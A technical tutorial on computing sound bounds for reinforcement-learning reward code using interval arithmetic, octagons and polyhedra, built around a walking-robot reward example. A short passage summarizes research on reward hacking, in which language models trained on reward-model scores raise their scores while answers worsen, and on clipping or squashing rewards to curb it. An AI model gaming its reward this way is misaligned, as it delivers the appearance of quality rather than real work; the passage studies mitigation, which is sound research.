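# Bounding the output of reward code with intervals, octagons and polyhedra

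## What it means to bound the output of reward code

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by trial and error. At every time step, the policy observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and a reward function computes a number, the reward, from the state and the action. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward over time. If the environment is a simulator, the reward function is usually an ordinary program with some arithmetic, a few if statements and perhaps a call into a physics library. *Reward code* here means the program that computes the reward for one time step.

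Bounding the output of reward code means finding lower and upper limits on the rewards it can return. These limits depend on the inputs, so the programmer first writes down an *input box*, the assumed lower and upper limits of every variable the code reads. The *output range* is the smallest interval that contains every reward the code returns on the allowed inputs. A *sound bound* is a computed interval that is certain to contain the output range, and it is *tight* when it equals the output range or nearly does. For a reward that never leaves [0, 1], the interval [−1000, 1000] is sound but too loose to be much use.

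Most reward code adds up separate terms. In LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, the programmer writes each term as its own method and sets its scale in a configuration file, and the framework finds the methods and adds up their values (*Developing Custom Reward Functions*). Somebody who reads only the method doesn't see how large the term becomes. Language models now write reward code too. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes Eureka, in which a model reads the simulator's source and a task description and writes candidate reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate, ranks the candidates by the task's own success metric, mutates the best one and repeats, so it can produce more reward functions than anyone will read line by line.

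### The running example

The following reward function is short, but it contains most of the constructs that give an analysis trouble:

r = exp(−(v−c)²/0.25) − 0.1·Σaᵢ² + 5·(d_prev−d) − [z < 0.8] − [z > 1.2] + x/√(x²+y²) − clip(F, 0, 0.5)

A condition in square brackets counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, and clip(F, 0, 0.5) limits F to the interval from 0 to 0.5. One can read the whole expression as a reward for a walking robot. It rewards matching a commanded speed c, penalizes effort in seventeen motors, rewards getting closer to a goal, penalizes a torso that is too low or too high, rewards pointing the right way, and penalizes a contact force.

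The input box has v in [−5, 5], c in [−1, 1], each aᵢ in [−0.4, 0.4], d_prev and d in [0, 10], z in [0, 2], and x and y in [1, 2]. F comes from the simulator and has no known limits. The robot moves so little in one time step that the old distance d_prev and the new distance d never differ by more than 0.05, but this condition does not fit into a box.

This function is simple enough to bound by hand because no variable occurs in more than one term. The terms can therefore reach their extremes independently, so adding their minimums gives the minimum output, and adding their maximums gives the maximum.

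The speed term equals 1 when v = c. It is smallest when v and c differ by 6, the most the box allows, where it equals exp(−144), about 3·10⁻⁶³, which is effectively zero. Each aᵢ² is at most 0.16, so the seventeen of them sum to at most 2.72 and the effort term subtracts at most 0.272. The progress term is five times a difference between −0.05 and 0.05, so it lies between −0.25 and 0.25. A torso can't be both below 0.8 and above 1.2, so the two height conditions together subtract either 0 or 1. The direction term grows with x and shrinks with y, so its minimum is 1/√5, at x = 1, y = 2, and its maximum is 2/√5, at x = 2, y = 1. Clipping bounds the last term even though F itself is unbounded.

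| Term | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, exp(−(v−c)²/0.25) | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Effort, −0.1·Σaᵢ² | −0.272 | 0.000 |
| Progress, 5·(d_prev−d) | −0.250 | 0.250 |
| Height, −[z < 0.8] − [z > 1.2] | −1.000 | 0.000 |
| Direction, x/√(x²+y²) | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Contact, −clip(F, 0, 0.5) | −0.500 | 0.000 |
| **Reward r** | **−1.575** | **2.144** |

The output range is thus about [−1.575, 2.144]. A sound tool rounds outward, so it would have to print 2.145 for the upper end. The exact value is 2.14443, and rounding it down would leave out a few rewards that the code returns.

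### What the range is good for

In the table, the direction term never drops below 0.447, so every reward includes almost half a point that the robot gets whatever it does. The height penalty is as large as the maximum speed reward, so a robot that tracks the commanded speed perfectly while crouching earns the same from those two terms as one that stands at the right height and ignores the command. The designer may want this, but should know about it before training the robot.

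In practice, a reward term can have the wrong size without crashing the program. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which learning agents assign electric cars to charging stations. The reward included a detour term with a weight of 1.0. The designers meant the term to range from 0 to 1, so the code divided the route distance by 10,000. For the two neural-network agents, however, another part of the program had already scaled the distance to [0, 1], so the term never exceeded about 0.0001. A simpler agent received the distance in metres, so its detour term worked, and the benchmark compared the agents as if they had trained on the same reward. A range for each term, computed from the distances that each agent actually passes in, would have shown the problem.

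A wrong constant can do similar damage even when the logic is correct. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) plants faults in *Treasure Grid*, a small test environment with large and small treasures. One fault cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so it makes sense for the agent to stay at small treasures instead of travelling to a large one.

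Some faults don't change the range of the reward at a single step. In their audit, Moumni and colleagues also found a penalty that was applied at every time step instead of once per event, in a pipeline where a counter of rejected cars was up to 125 times too high. The reward at each step stays within the same limits either way, so we can't tell from a bound on one step how often a penalty recurs.

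Over many steps the range limits the return, which is the total reward that the policy tries to maximize. Usually a reward t steps in the future counts with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds r_max, then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ≤ r_max·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, the return of the running example is at most about 214.4 and, by the same argument, at least about −157.5. Many training algorithms include a critic, which is a neural network that predicts the return. A critic that predicts 500 for this robot is certainly wrong. If episodes can end early, r_max must not be negative for the upper limit to hold at every episode length, and the smallest reward must not be positive for the lower limit to hold. For example, if every reward lies between −2 and −1, then r_max/(1−γ) is −100, but an episode that stops after one step can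 return −1. The running example meets both conditions.

Some experimental evidence from a different setting also suggests that a ceiling on the reward helps. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained on the scores of a reward model, a neural network that learned from human preferences to grade answers. The language model can learn to raise its score while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. The paper replaces the score r with min(r, 5.0) and also tries other ceilings. Lower ceilings reduced the score and raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to the starting model's.

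But the kind of limit matters. In the same study, training on the raw score for one pass over the data left the model with a length-controlled win rate of 0.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answer quality. A sigmoid, which squeezes the score into the interval from 0 to 1, gave 70.8%. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running average gave 0.0%. The study doesn't isolate the reason, but a ceiling that follows the average can rise along with the hacking and so do little to limit the score. The benefit also varied by model, since Qwen3-4B-Base showed no evident collapse even on raw scores.

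These were learned scores for text, so the result isn't a finding about reward code. The proposed explanation would carry over, at least in part. Large rewards make returns vary more, which makes the critic's regression problem harder. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1−γ)². A quantity's standard deviation can't exceed half the width of the interval that contains it, so in the running example the standard deviation of the return is at most about 186 at γ = 0.99.

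### Abstract interpretation

Working through the terms by hand is impractical for two hundred lines of unfamiliar Python. Testing on random inputs is practical at that size, but the largest reward found in a million trials may be below the true maximum, so it can't be used as an upper bound. Even for the speed term alone, inputs drawn uniformly from the box give a value above 0.9 only about 3% of the time.

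Abstract interpretation is a general theory of how to run a program on whole sets of inputs at once. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977, and *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives a full account of its use for numbers.

A state assigns a value to every variable in a program. Normal execution runs the instructions on one state. In principle, one could instead start with every state the input box allows and apply each instruction in turn to the whole set. The rewards in the final set would be exactly the possible rewards. But these sets are usually infinite and quickly take on shapes that no computer can store.

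So the analysis uses only sets from an *abstract domain*, a family of sets that a computer can store and update. The simplest useful domain consists of boxes, with one interval per variable. The computer stores a description of each set, such as the pair (0, 10) for the variable d. The *concretization* of a description A, written conc(A), is the set of all states that fit A, which in this example are those with 0 ≤ d ≤ 10.

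Each instruction then needs a *transfer function*, a rule that computes the description after the instruction from the description before it. For the subtraction d_prev − d in the progress term, the result depends heavily on the domain. If the domain records only signs, it describes both distances as non-negative. Their difference can have any sign, so the result is *top*, the abstract value that allows anything. Miné shows the same loss of precision in a function that computes a remainder by repeated subtraction. With intervals, [0, 10] minus [0, 10] gives [−10, 10], and multiplying by 5 puts the progress term in [−50, 50]. A domain that can also store that the two distances differ by at most 0.05 gives [−0.25, 0.25], the true range. All three results are correct, but only the last is precise enough to be useful to the designer.

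The requirement on a transfer function is easy to state. Let f be the effect of an instruction on a set of states, and f# the transfer function for it. Then f# is sound if, for every description A,

f(conc(A)) ⊆ conc(f#(A)).

The new description must cover every state that the instruction can produce from a state covered by the old one, and it may cover more. Soundness carries over from one instruction to the next. If a description A covers the actual states S, then f(S) ⊆ f(conc(A)) ⊆ conc(f#(A)), so the next description covers the actual states too. Whoever builds the tool has to prove soundness once for each kind of instruction. It then holds for every program made of those instructions, including programs the builder has never seen.

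To handle branches, the analysis needs one more operation, the *join*, which merges the descriptions of two paths where they meet again. States that pass the test z < 0.8 get a penalty of 1, and the rest get 0. For boxes, the join is the smallest box that contains both descriptions, so the penalty after the join lies in [0, 1]. This interval includes values the code never produces, such as 0.5, but that is harmless here because the interval's endpoints are correct.

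If the code calls a simulator function whose source is missing, the analysis can also assign top to the result as a last resort and continue. F is such a result, and the reward stays bounded only because the code clips F afterwards.

No tool can find the exact output range of all reward code. For any program P, one can write reward code that reads a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This reward code always finishes. If n has no upper limit, the largest reward is 1 exactly when P eventually stops. A tool that found the exact output range of all reward code could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to all non-trivial properties of what programs do. On a real machine there are finitely many possible inputs, so one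 could in principle try them all, but the 25 inputs of the running example, stored as 64-bit numbers, have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ combinations of bits.

Every verification method involves a trade-off. In Miné's account, which follows a classification by the Cousots, an interactive prover relies on a person to guide the proof, a model checker handles only certain kinds of program or a finite part of their behaviour, and static analysis by abstract interpretation runs automatically on the original source but sometimes returns an answer that is too imprecise. A richer domain usually makes the answer more precise and the analysis slower.

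### Reading a sound bound

A sound bound covers every allowed input, including those no tester thought of. If a tool returns a sound bound of [−1.575, 2.145] for the running example, then no allowed input produces a reward of 2.2.

A correct bound may have ends that no input reaches. Urban (2025) explains this with a shopping bill in the lecture course *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85. Rounding each price up to the next ten dollars gives a total of $90, while the real total is $75.60. A shopper with $100 can rely on the rounded total to know they can pay. A shopper with $80 gets a false alarm, because the rounded total is over budget but the real one isn't. Similarly, suppose the designer of reward code wants to be sure that r never exceeds 3. The upper bound of 2.145 proves it. An analysis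 that handles every other term perfectly but loses the link between d_prev and d returns an upper bound of about 51.9, which neither proves that r stays within the limit nor shows that the code is at fault.

A bound can be exactly tight even if the simulator can never produce the worst input. To earn 2.144, the robot must match its commanded speed and close in on the goal as fast as the limits allow, with all seventeen motors at zero. The code would return 2.144 for that state, but the simulator's physics may never lead there. The input box alone defines the output range, regardless of which states the simulator can reach.

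The more dangerous gap occurs when the simulator produces an input that the box excludes. Suppose an episode ends and the simulator puts the robot back at its starting point, but d_prev still holds the last distance from the old episode. The current distance and d_prev can then differ by 10, and the progress term can reach 50 in a single step. The bound of 2.145 is sound only for the inputs the analysis assumed, which don't include this one. An analysis of the charging benchmark's detour term could mislead in the same way. If it assumed distances in metres up to 10,000, it would give a reassuring [0, 1], but the real term would still be ten thousand times smaller.

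### Existing tools

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published analyzer that computes the output range of reward code by abstract interpretation, and no benchmark for the task. The closest tool is Sheridan's *goodhart* (2026), a Python package that checks a reward design before training. The user declares the type and value of each reward term in a configuration file or in an annotation on the reward function, and the package applies 44 rules to these declarations. The rules check for problems such as a penalty that makes dying early the best plan, or a loop that earns more reward than reaching the goal. Of the 44 rules, 24 have links to machine-checked proofs.

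These questions are useful, and most of them can't be answered with a range. But the documentation describes no step that derives a range from the source code. In its example, the velocity term has a declared value of 0.5, which is the coefficient in the code. At a velocity of 10 the term equals 5, so bounding it requires limits on the velocity. The companion *Reward Failure Dataset* holds 135 documented failures and 78 well-designed rewards, with each entry's reward structure encoded as typed terms in the same way. It could supply good test cases for a range analysis if someone went back to the original code and added a range for each input.

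The bounds on the running example, here and in what follows, are therefore original calculations, and no published tool has produced or checked them.

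## Interval bounds on arithmetic

A box stores one interval per variable, so an analysis that uses boxes needs rules for calculating with intervals instead of numbers. Ramon Moore published such rules in 1966, and the Cousots adopted them for program analysis ten years later. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the rules are:

| Operation | Interval of the result |
|---|---|
| x + y | [a+c, b+d] |
| x − y | [a−d, b−c] |
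| x·y | [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)] |
| x/y, if [c, d] does not contain 0 | [a, b]·[1/d, 1/c] |
| f(x), for an increasing f such as exp | [f(a), f(b)] |
| f(x), for a decreasing f | [f(b), f(a)] |

Subtraction pairs each endpoint of the first interval with the opposite endpoint of the second, because a difference is largest when the first number is as large as possible and the second as small as possible. Multiplication needs all four products of endpoints because a negative factor reverses the order. For example, [−2, 3]·[−5, 1] is [−15, 10], where the upper end, 10, is the product of the two lower ends. The four products are enough because xy is linear in x for a fixed y, so its extremes occur at the endpoints of x's interval. The same holds for y.

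Dividing by an interval that contains 0 usually gives no bound on the result. Hickey, Ju and van Emden point out in *Interval Arithmetic* that if y lies in [−1, 1], then 1/y can be any number up to −1 or any number from 1 upwards. The only interval that covers both ranges is the whole number line.

The analysis goes through an expression once, from the inputs outward, and applies one rule per operation. The time it takes is therefore linear in the size of the expression, as Miné notes. The running example has 55 operations if each comparison and the clip count as one, so bounding it takes 55 steps. Without F, the example's input box has 2²⁴ corners, almost 17 million, and trying them all would still miss the largest reward, because the speed term reaches its maximum of 1 inside the box, where v = c. At every corner v and c differ by at least 4, so the speed term is at most exp(−64), about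 1.6·10⁻²⁸.

A method this fast can't always be exact. Lorkowski, Kosheleva and Kreinovich recall in *Every Function Computable by an Arithmetic SUE Expression is a Ratio* that finding the exact range of an arithmetic expression is NP-hard in general. In practice, every known exact algorithm takes impractically long on some expressions.

### When the computed range is exact

The computed interval is exactly the output range if each variable occurs only once in the expression and every operation is continuous on the intervals it receives. Walster (2001), in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, credits this result to Moore, who proved it for arithmetic on finite numbers without division by zero.

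It holds for a sum L + R if the rules have already found the exact ranges of L and R. For any s in the range of L and any t in the range of R, some choice of inputs makes L equal to s and some choice makes R equal to t. L and R share no variable, so both choices can be made together, and s + t is a possible result. The addition rule covers exactly these sums. The same argument works for the other operations, and repeating it from the inputs outward covers the whole expression.

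The argument requires L to take every value between its limits. Continuous operations guarantee this, because a continuous function maps bounded intervals to a bounded interval without gaps, as Hickey and colleagues prove. A jump in the code can make L skip values. For example, let s be 1 if z < 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Then (s − 0.5)² always equals 0.25. But a box stores s as [0, 1], so s − 0.5 becomes [−0.5, 0.5] and the square becomes [0, 0.25], even though z occurs only once.

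The effort term in the running example adds the squares of seventeen different variables, so its computed range is exact, as it is for any sum whose terms use separate variables. The progress term's range of [−50, 50] is also exact for the box, which contains a state with d_prev = 10 and d = 0. That range is too wide only because the box leaves out the 0.05 limit.

### The speed term

The speed term uses v and c once each, so an exact bound should be possible. Whether the analysis finds it depends on how the programmer wrote the square. Suppose the code computes the error first and multiplies it by itself:

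```
err = v - c
sq = err * err
r_speed = exp(-sq / 0.25)
```

The table compares the ordinary multiplication rule with a separate rule for squares.

| Quantity | Multiplication rule | Squaring rule |
|---|---|---|
| err | [−6, 6] | [−6, 6] |
| sq | [−36, 36] | [0, 36] |
| −sq/0.25 | [−144, 144] | [−144, 0] |
| r_speed | [e⁻¹⁴⁴, e¹⁴⁴] | [e⁻¹⁴⁴, 1] |

The multiplication rule treats the two factors as separate numbers, so it allows the first to be −6 while the second is 6. Their product is then −36, which is impossible for a square. The exponential turns this into an upper bound of e¹⁴⁴, about 3.5·10⁶², which is sound but too large to be useful. The squaring rule gives the exact upper bound, 1.

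The same mistake has a smaller effect on the effort term, which has no exponential. If the code computes each square as a product, the term's range becomes [−0.272, 0.272] instead of [−0.272, 0]. The lower end is still correct, but the upper end is too high, as if the robot could earn reward by using its motors.

The squaring rule for an interval [a, b] has three cases. If a ≥ 0, the result is [a², b²]. If b ≤ 0, it is [b², a²]. If a < 0 < b, it is [0, max(a², b²)]. Squaring needs its own rule because no expression for x² that uses only the four basic operations gives the exact range on every interval. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta cite a proof of this in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*.

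Lorkowski and colleagues explain part of the reason. They count intermediate results as well as inputs, so err must also occur only once. They show that any function computable under this restriction with the four basic operations is a ratio of two polynomials, each linear in every variable separately. The square of x doesn't have this form. Some functions that do, such as xy + yz + zx, still have no single-use version. With all three variables in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3] for this sum, but the true range is [−1, 3].

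An analyzer for reward code therefore has to recognize squares however the programmer writes them. `err**2` is easy to recognize. For `err * err`, the analyzer must check that both factors are the same expression. That check would miss `(v - c) * (c - v)`, which equals minus the square of `v - c` and which a programmer could well write inside the exponential to save a minus sign.

Two programs that compute the same reward can thus get very different bounds. This can happen with operations other than squaring too, because each interval rule may be the best possible for its own operation, but a chain of such rules is generally not the best possible for the whole expression. Miné's *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* gives this as the reason even simple rewrites that preserve a program's meaning can drastically change the results of an analysis.

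Compilers rewrite code for speed, which can tighten or loosen its interval bounds. *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives an example of each. In the first, a lies in [−1, 1], b in [1, 2] and c in [−2, −1]. Interval arithmetic bounds ab + ac by [−4, 4]. To save a multiplication, the compiler changes the expression to a(b + c), which tightens the bound to the exact range, [−1, 1]. In the second, a and b both lie in [10, 20], and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of 1/(1 + a/b), [1/3, 2/3]. To save a division, the compiler changes the expression to b/(a + b), which widens the bound to [0.25, 1].

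### Terms that compete for one variable

The product `err * err` is an example of the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic loses precision because it treats two uses of one variable as independent. Similarly, x − x always equals 0, but the subtraction rule returns an interval twice as wide as that of x.

Reward code has this problem whenever two terms want different values of the same variable. Consider

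exp(−x²) + exp(−(x−1)²)

with x in [−5, 5]. The first term rewards x for being near 0 and the second for being near 1. Each can reach 1, so the computed upper bound is 2. But no x satisfies both terms fully. The best compromise is x = 0.5, where each term equals exp(−0.25), and the true maximum is about 1.56. If the second target moves from 1 to 3, the true maximum falls to about 1.0001, while the computed bound stays at 2. The more the terms conflict, the looser the bound becomes.

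An interval bound stays exact when a variable appears in two terms if both terms reach the relevant extreme at the same value of the variable. For x in [a, b], the sum x + x gets the interval [2a, 2b], which is exact. Similarly, exp(−x²) + 1/(1+x²) gets an upper bound of 2 and reaches it at x = 0, where both terms peak.

Sometimes algebra removes the conflict. Suppose a reward pays v for speed and charges 0.1v² for energy, with v in [0, 10]. Interval arithmetic pairs the highest speed with the lowest energy cost and returns [−10, 10]. The true range is [0, 2.5], because the best speed is 5, and at 10 the charge cancels the whole payment. Completing the square gives

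v − 0.1v² = 2.5 − 0.1(v − 5)²

in which v occurs once, and the rules then return exactly [0, 2.5]. Kosheleva and colleagues note that this works for every quadratic expression in one variable, provided the analyzer has the squaring rule.

They also show where such rewriting must fail, even if the analyzer has an exact rule for every whole-number power. Their example is x³ − xy. For x in [0, 1] and a fixed y between 1 and 3, its minimum is −2y√y/(3√3). The interval rules they consider can only combine endpoints by arithmetic and by choosing among cases, so they can't produce the square root in this formula, and no rewriting can be exact on every box. This is a limit of the interval rules, since ordinary calculus finds the minimum easily.

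Most reward functions have more than two terms, and the slack accumulates. Let the reward be w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ with positive weights, and let Mᵢ be the largest value of fᵢ. The computed upper bound is at best w₁M₁ + … + wₙMₙ. Adding another term can't shrink the gap between this sum and the true maximum, because it raises the sum by its weight times its maximum and can't raise the true maximum by more than that. Doubling every weight doubles the gap. For example, the sum of the ten terms exp(−(x−k)²), with targets k from 0 to 9, gets an upper bound of 10 but never exceeds about 1.77.

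Urban shows the same effect in a small neural network, which is also a sequence of weighted sums. Two inputs, p and q, lie in [0, 1]. The first layer computes p + q + 4, which lies in [4, 6], and 0.5p + 0.5q + 3, which lies in [3, 4]. The next layer subtracts the second from the first. Interval arithmetic returns [0, 3], but the two numbers rise and fall together, so the true range of the difference is [1, 2]. By the last layer, the first output score has a computed range of [−4, 4] and a true range of [−1, 1], while the second has a computed range of [0, 10] and a true range of [2, 8]. The true ranges show that the second score is always higher, but the analysis raises a false alarm because the computed ranges overlap.

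The slack in the interval bound on a sum can only come from terms that share a variable, so a designer can find it by listing the inputs that occur in more than one term. Bounds on groups of terms that share no variables with each other add up without loss. To tighten the bound within a group, the analysis can split the input box into smaller pieces or use linearization, which replaces nonlinear expressions with linear ones that enclose them.

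### Inputs without limits

If an input has no known limit, its interval gets an infinite end, so the rules need conventions for arithmetic with ∞. A finite number plus ∞ is ∞. Addition never combines ∞ with −∞, because it only adds lower ends to lower ends and upper ends to upper ends. For multiplication, Miné sets 0·∞ to 0, because 0 times any finite number is 0, however large. With this convention, [0, 1]·[1, ∞] is [0, ∞]. A tool has to implement this convention explicitly, since ordinary floating-point arithmetic returns "not a number" for 0·∞.

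If the reward contains the term 2v and nothing limits v, the term's true range is infinite, so no abstract domain can return a finite sound bound. To get a finite bound, the programmer has to supply a limit or change the code. The progress term is different because the limit on the difference between the two distances keeps its true range finite, even if both distances can grow forever.

An infinite bound on one term makes the total's bound infinite on the same side, regardless of the other terms, so a tool should also print each term's range. The total's other bound can still be finite. For example, if the seventeen motor inputs had no limits, the effort term would lie in [−∞, 0]. The reward would then have no lower bound, but its upper bound would still be 2.144, and the upper bound on the return would still be 214.4.

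A saturating function, which levels off for large inputs, restores a finite range. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is increasing and approaches −1 and 1, so tanh(v) lies in [−1, 1] even when v is unbounded. The exponential in the speed term has the same effect. When v is unbounded, the squared error lies in [0, ∞], but the term still lies in [0, 1]. However, if the analyzer uses the multiplication rule for the square, the term's upper bound becomes infinite. The saturating function must also be applied after any operation whose result can grow without limit. For example, 2·tanh(v) stays within [−2, 2], but v·tanh(v) has no upper limit.

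When a variable's range is infinite, the dependency problem can make interval arithmetic lose a bound entirely. For an unbounded v, it gives v − 0.1v² the range [−∞, ∞]. Completing the square to get 2.5 − 0.1(v − 5)² gives the exact range, [−∞, 2.5].

Walster warns that Moore's result can fail once infinite values are allowed, even when a variable is used only once, and traces the failure to division. For example, if x is in [1, ∞], the inner division in 1/(1/x) gives [0, 1], which includes a 0 that no finite x produces. A simple analyzer then reports a possible division by zero and returns top, although the true values are just those of x. Walster extends the number system further so that the result holds again.

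### Rounding

A computer stores the endpoints with finitely many digits, so a sound tool must round outward (lower ends down, upper ends up) after every operation and when it prints the final bound. Moore recognized that outward rounding preserves the guarantee on a real machine, according to the *Draft Standard For Interval Arithmetic*, an earlier version of the standard that the engineering association IEEE (2015) approved.

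With 64-bit numbers, outward rounding typically widens each result by about one part in 10¹⁶, which is negligible for the running example. Hickey and colleagues likewise attribute wide intervals mainly to repeated variables rather than rounding.

The reward code also rounds. If the tool and the code use the same number format, outward rounding covers this for basic arithmetic, because rounding a number inside the exact interval can't take it outside the outward-rounded one. If the formats differ, the tool has to allow for the difference. Many simulators compute in 32-bit numbers, and the 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which lies outside a narrow 64-bit interval around 0.1.

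Rewriting an expression to tighten its bound carries a similar risk. The IEEE draft mentions compilers that simplify (1.0 + x) − 1.0 to x. For x = 10⁻¹⁷, the original code returns 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, because 1.0 + x rounds to 1.0. An analyzer that simplified the expression first would return a tiny interval around 10⁻¹⁷, which excludes 0. To stay sound, the analyzer has to add a margin for the original code's rounding errors.

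## Octagons and polyhedra for related variables

Interval arithmetic bounds the progress term, 5·(d_prev−d), to [−50, 50]. That is 200 times wider than the term's true range, because a box cannot store the fact that the two distances never differ by more than 0.05. A *relational domain* is an abstract domain that can store such facts. Octagons can represent only a few simple kinds of constraint between variables, but are fairly fast to compute with. Polyhedra can represent every linear constraint, but the analysis can take exponential time.

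### Octagons

An octagon is the set of states that satisfy a list of constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are variables and c is a number. The list can include d_prev − d ≤ 0.05, and it can include limits on a single variable, because x ≤ 3 means the same as x + x ≤ 6. It can't include x − 2y ≤ 1, because one coefficient is 2, or most constraints on three variables. With two variables the set has at most eight sides, hence the name. Miné proposed octagons in *The Octagon Abstract Domain* as a compromise between boxes and polyhedra. They extend his earlier *zones*, which allow differences x − y ≤ c and limits on single variables but no sums.

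The algorithms need every constraint as a bound on a difference. To get there, the analysis gives each variable x two entries: x⁺, which stands for x, and x⁻, which stands for −x. The constraint x + y ≤ c then becomes x⁺ − y⁻ ≤ c, and x ≤ c becomes x⁺ − x⁻ ≤ 2c. All the bounds fit into a matrix with one row and one column per entry, where each cell holds the upper limit on the column's entry minus the row's entry. For the two distances, with both in [0, 10] and at most 0.05 apart, the matrix starts out like this:

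| | d_prev⁺ | d_prev⁻ | d⁺ | d⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d_prev⁺** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | ∞ |
| **d_prev⁻** | 20 | 0 | ∞ | 0.05 |
| **d⁺** | 0.05 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| **d⁻** | ∞ | 0.05 | 20 | 0 |

The 20 in the second row means 2·d_prev ≤ 20. Every constraint between two different variables appears twice, so the two constraints with a bound of 0.05 take up four cells. The cells with ∞ are for d_prev + d and its negative, for which no limit has been entered.

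The sum has limits, though, because both distances do. A procedure called *strong closure* finds the tightest value for every cell, using two kinds of deduction.

1. It adds bounds along chains. The sum d_prev + d equals 2·d_prev + (d − d_prev), so it is at most 20 + 0.05 = 20.05. In the same way, −d_prev − d is at most 0 + 0.05 = 0.05. Finding the best chain for every cell is the same problem as finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map, and the standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves it by trying each entry in turn as a stop on the way.
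2. It averages limits on single variables. No chain connects 2·d_prev ≤ 20 with 2d ≤ 20, because the two bounds have no entry in common. But adding them and halving the result gives d_prev + d ≤ 20, which improves on 20.05. Averaging the two lower limits replaces 0.05 with 0, so d_prev + d ≥ 0.

After this, no cell can be lowered further, and for each limit, some state in the octagon reaches it exactly. Miné's original algorithm alternates between the two kinds of deduction. According to Miné's later tutorial, Bagnara and colleagues proved that it is enough to finish all the chains and then average once.

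Closure can also fill in limits that the programmer left out. If the input box had no limits for d, the chains through d_prev would limit d to [−0.05, 10.05]. Closure also matters whenever the code overwrites a variable. Suppose the matrix contains x − t ≤ 1 and t − y ≤ 1, and the next statement assigns a new value to t. The analysis has to delete both constraints, and it keeps x − y ≤ 2 only if closure has already added it to the matrix.

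A third use is to detect contradictory assumptions. If a user enters d_prev ≤ 1, d ≥ 5 and a difference of at most 0.05 between the two, one chain of constraints leads from an entry back to itself with a total of 2 + 0.05 − 10 + 0.05 = −7.9. This would make a number smaller than itself, so no state satisfies the constraints. A tool should report this as an error, because any bound is sound for an empty set of inputs.

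For N variables, the matrix has 4N² cells, and closure takes time proportional to N³. The 25 inputs of the running example need 2,500 cells and roughly 125,000 elementary steps per closure, which is trivial for a modern computer. A thousand variables need 4 million cells and 8 billion steps per closure, and the analysis may have to close the matrix after many of the program's statements.

### The progress term

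Suppose the reward code computes the progress term in two statements:

```
delta = d_prev - d
r_progress = 5 * delta
```

Octagons have exact update rules for only a few assignments, such as x = c, x = y + c and x = −y + c. The subtraction delta = d_prev − d has no exact rule, because describing its result exactly would require a constraint on three variables. However, the matrix holds limits on d_prev − d. If the analysis uses these limits, it bounds delta to [−0.05, 0.05], and multiplying by 5 gives the true range, [−0.25, 0.25].

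Miné's tutorial gives a fast rule for assignments that have no exact update. The rule uses interval arithmetic to bound the new variable and its difference from each other variable. In his example, the program subtracts one variable from another, both variables lie in [0, 10], and the analysis has stored the fact that the difference is never negative. The rule doesn't use that fact, so it returns [−10, 10] for the result, while polyhedra return [0, 10]. The tool therefore has to look up the stored bound on the difference.

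On the progress term, this rule gives ±50 with zones. Octagons also store sums, so the rule derives delta ≤ d_prev and delta + d ≤ 10. Together with d_prev ≤ d + 0.05, these give 2·delta ≤ 10.05, so strong closure narrows the term to ±25.125. That is still a hundred times too wide, even though the matrix contained the right bound from the start.

No relational domain can find the 0.05 limit from the reward code alone, because the code takes d_prev and d as separate inputs and allows a call with d_prev = 10 and d = 0. Somebody has to supply the constraint or derive it from the rest of the simulator. For example, if the robot never moves faster than 5 metres per second and a time step lasts 0.01 seconds, its distance to a fixed goal can change by at most 0.05 metres per step. This argument fails if the goal moves, or if d_prev still holds a value from the previous episode.

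The programmer can also write the assumption into the code as an assertion:

```
assert abs(d_prev - d) <= 0.05
```

Octagons handle this test exactly by lowering the cells for the two differences. If the simulator breaks the assumption, the program stops with an error instead of returning a reward outside the computed bound. In practice, the programmer would allow a small margin for rounding.

Octagons are sensitive to how the programmer writes the term. Suppose the code multiplies first:

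```
a = 5 * d_prev
b = 5 * d
r_progress = a - b
```

An octagon can't store a = 5·d_prev, because of the coefficient 5. It can only keep limits such as 0 ≤ a − d_prev ≤ 40. These allow a to be 40.05 when d_prev is 0.05 and d is 0, although a would really be 0.25. Even with the best possible octagon after every statement, the computed range is [−40.05, 40.05]. The same loss occurs if one distance is in metres and the other in centimetres. Polyhedra can store all of these equations.

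### Polyhedra

A polyhedron is the set of states that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Each inequality can involve any number of variables, with any coefficients. Cousot and Halbwachs introduced polyhedra to program analysis in 1978. A bounded polyhedron can also be described by its corners, since every state in it is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Describing an unbounded polyhedron requires *rays* as well, which are directions in which one can travel forever without leaving the polyhedron.

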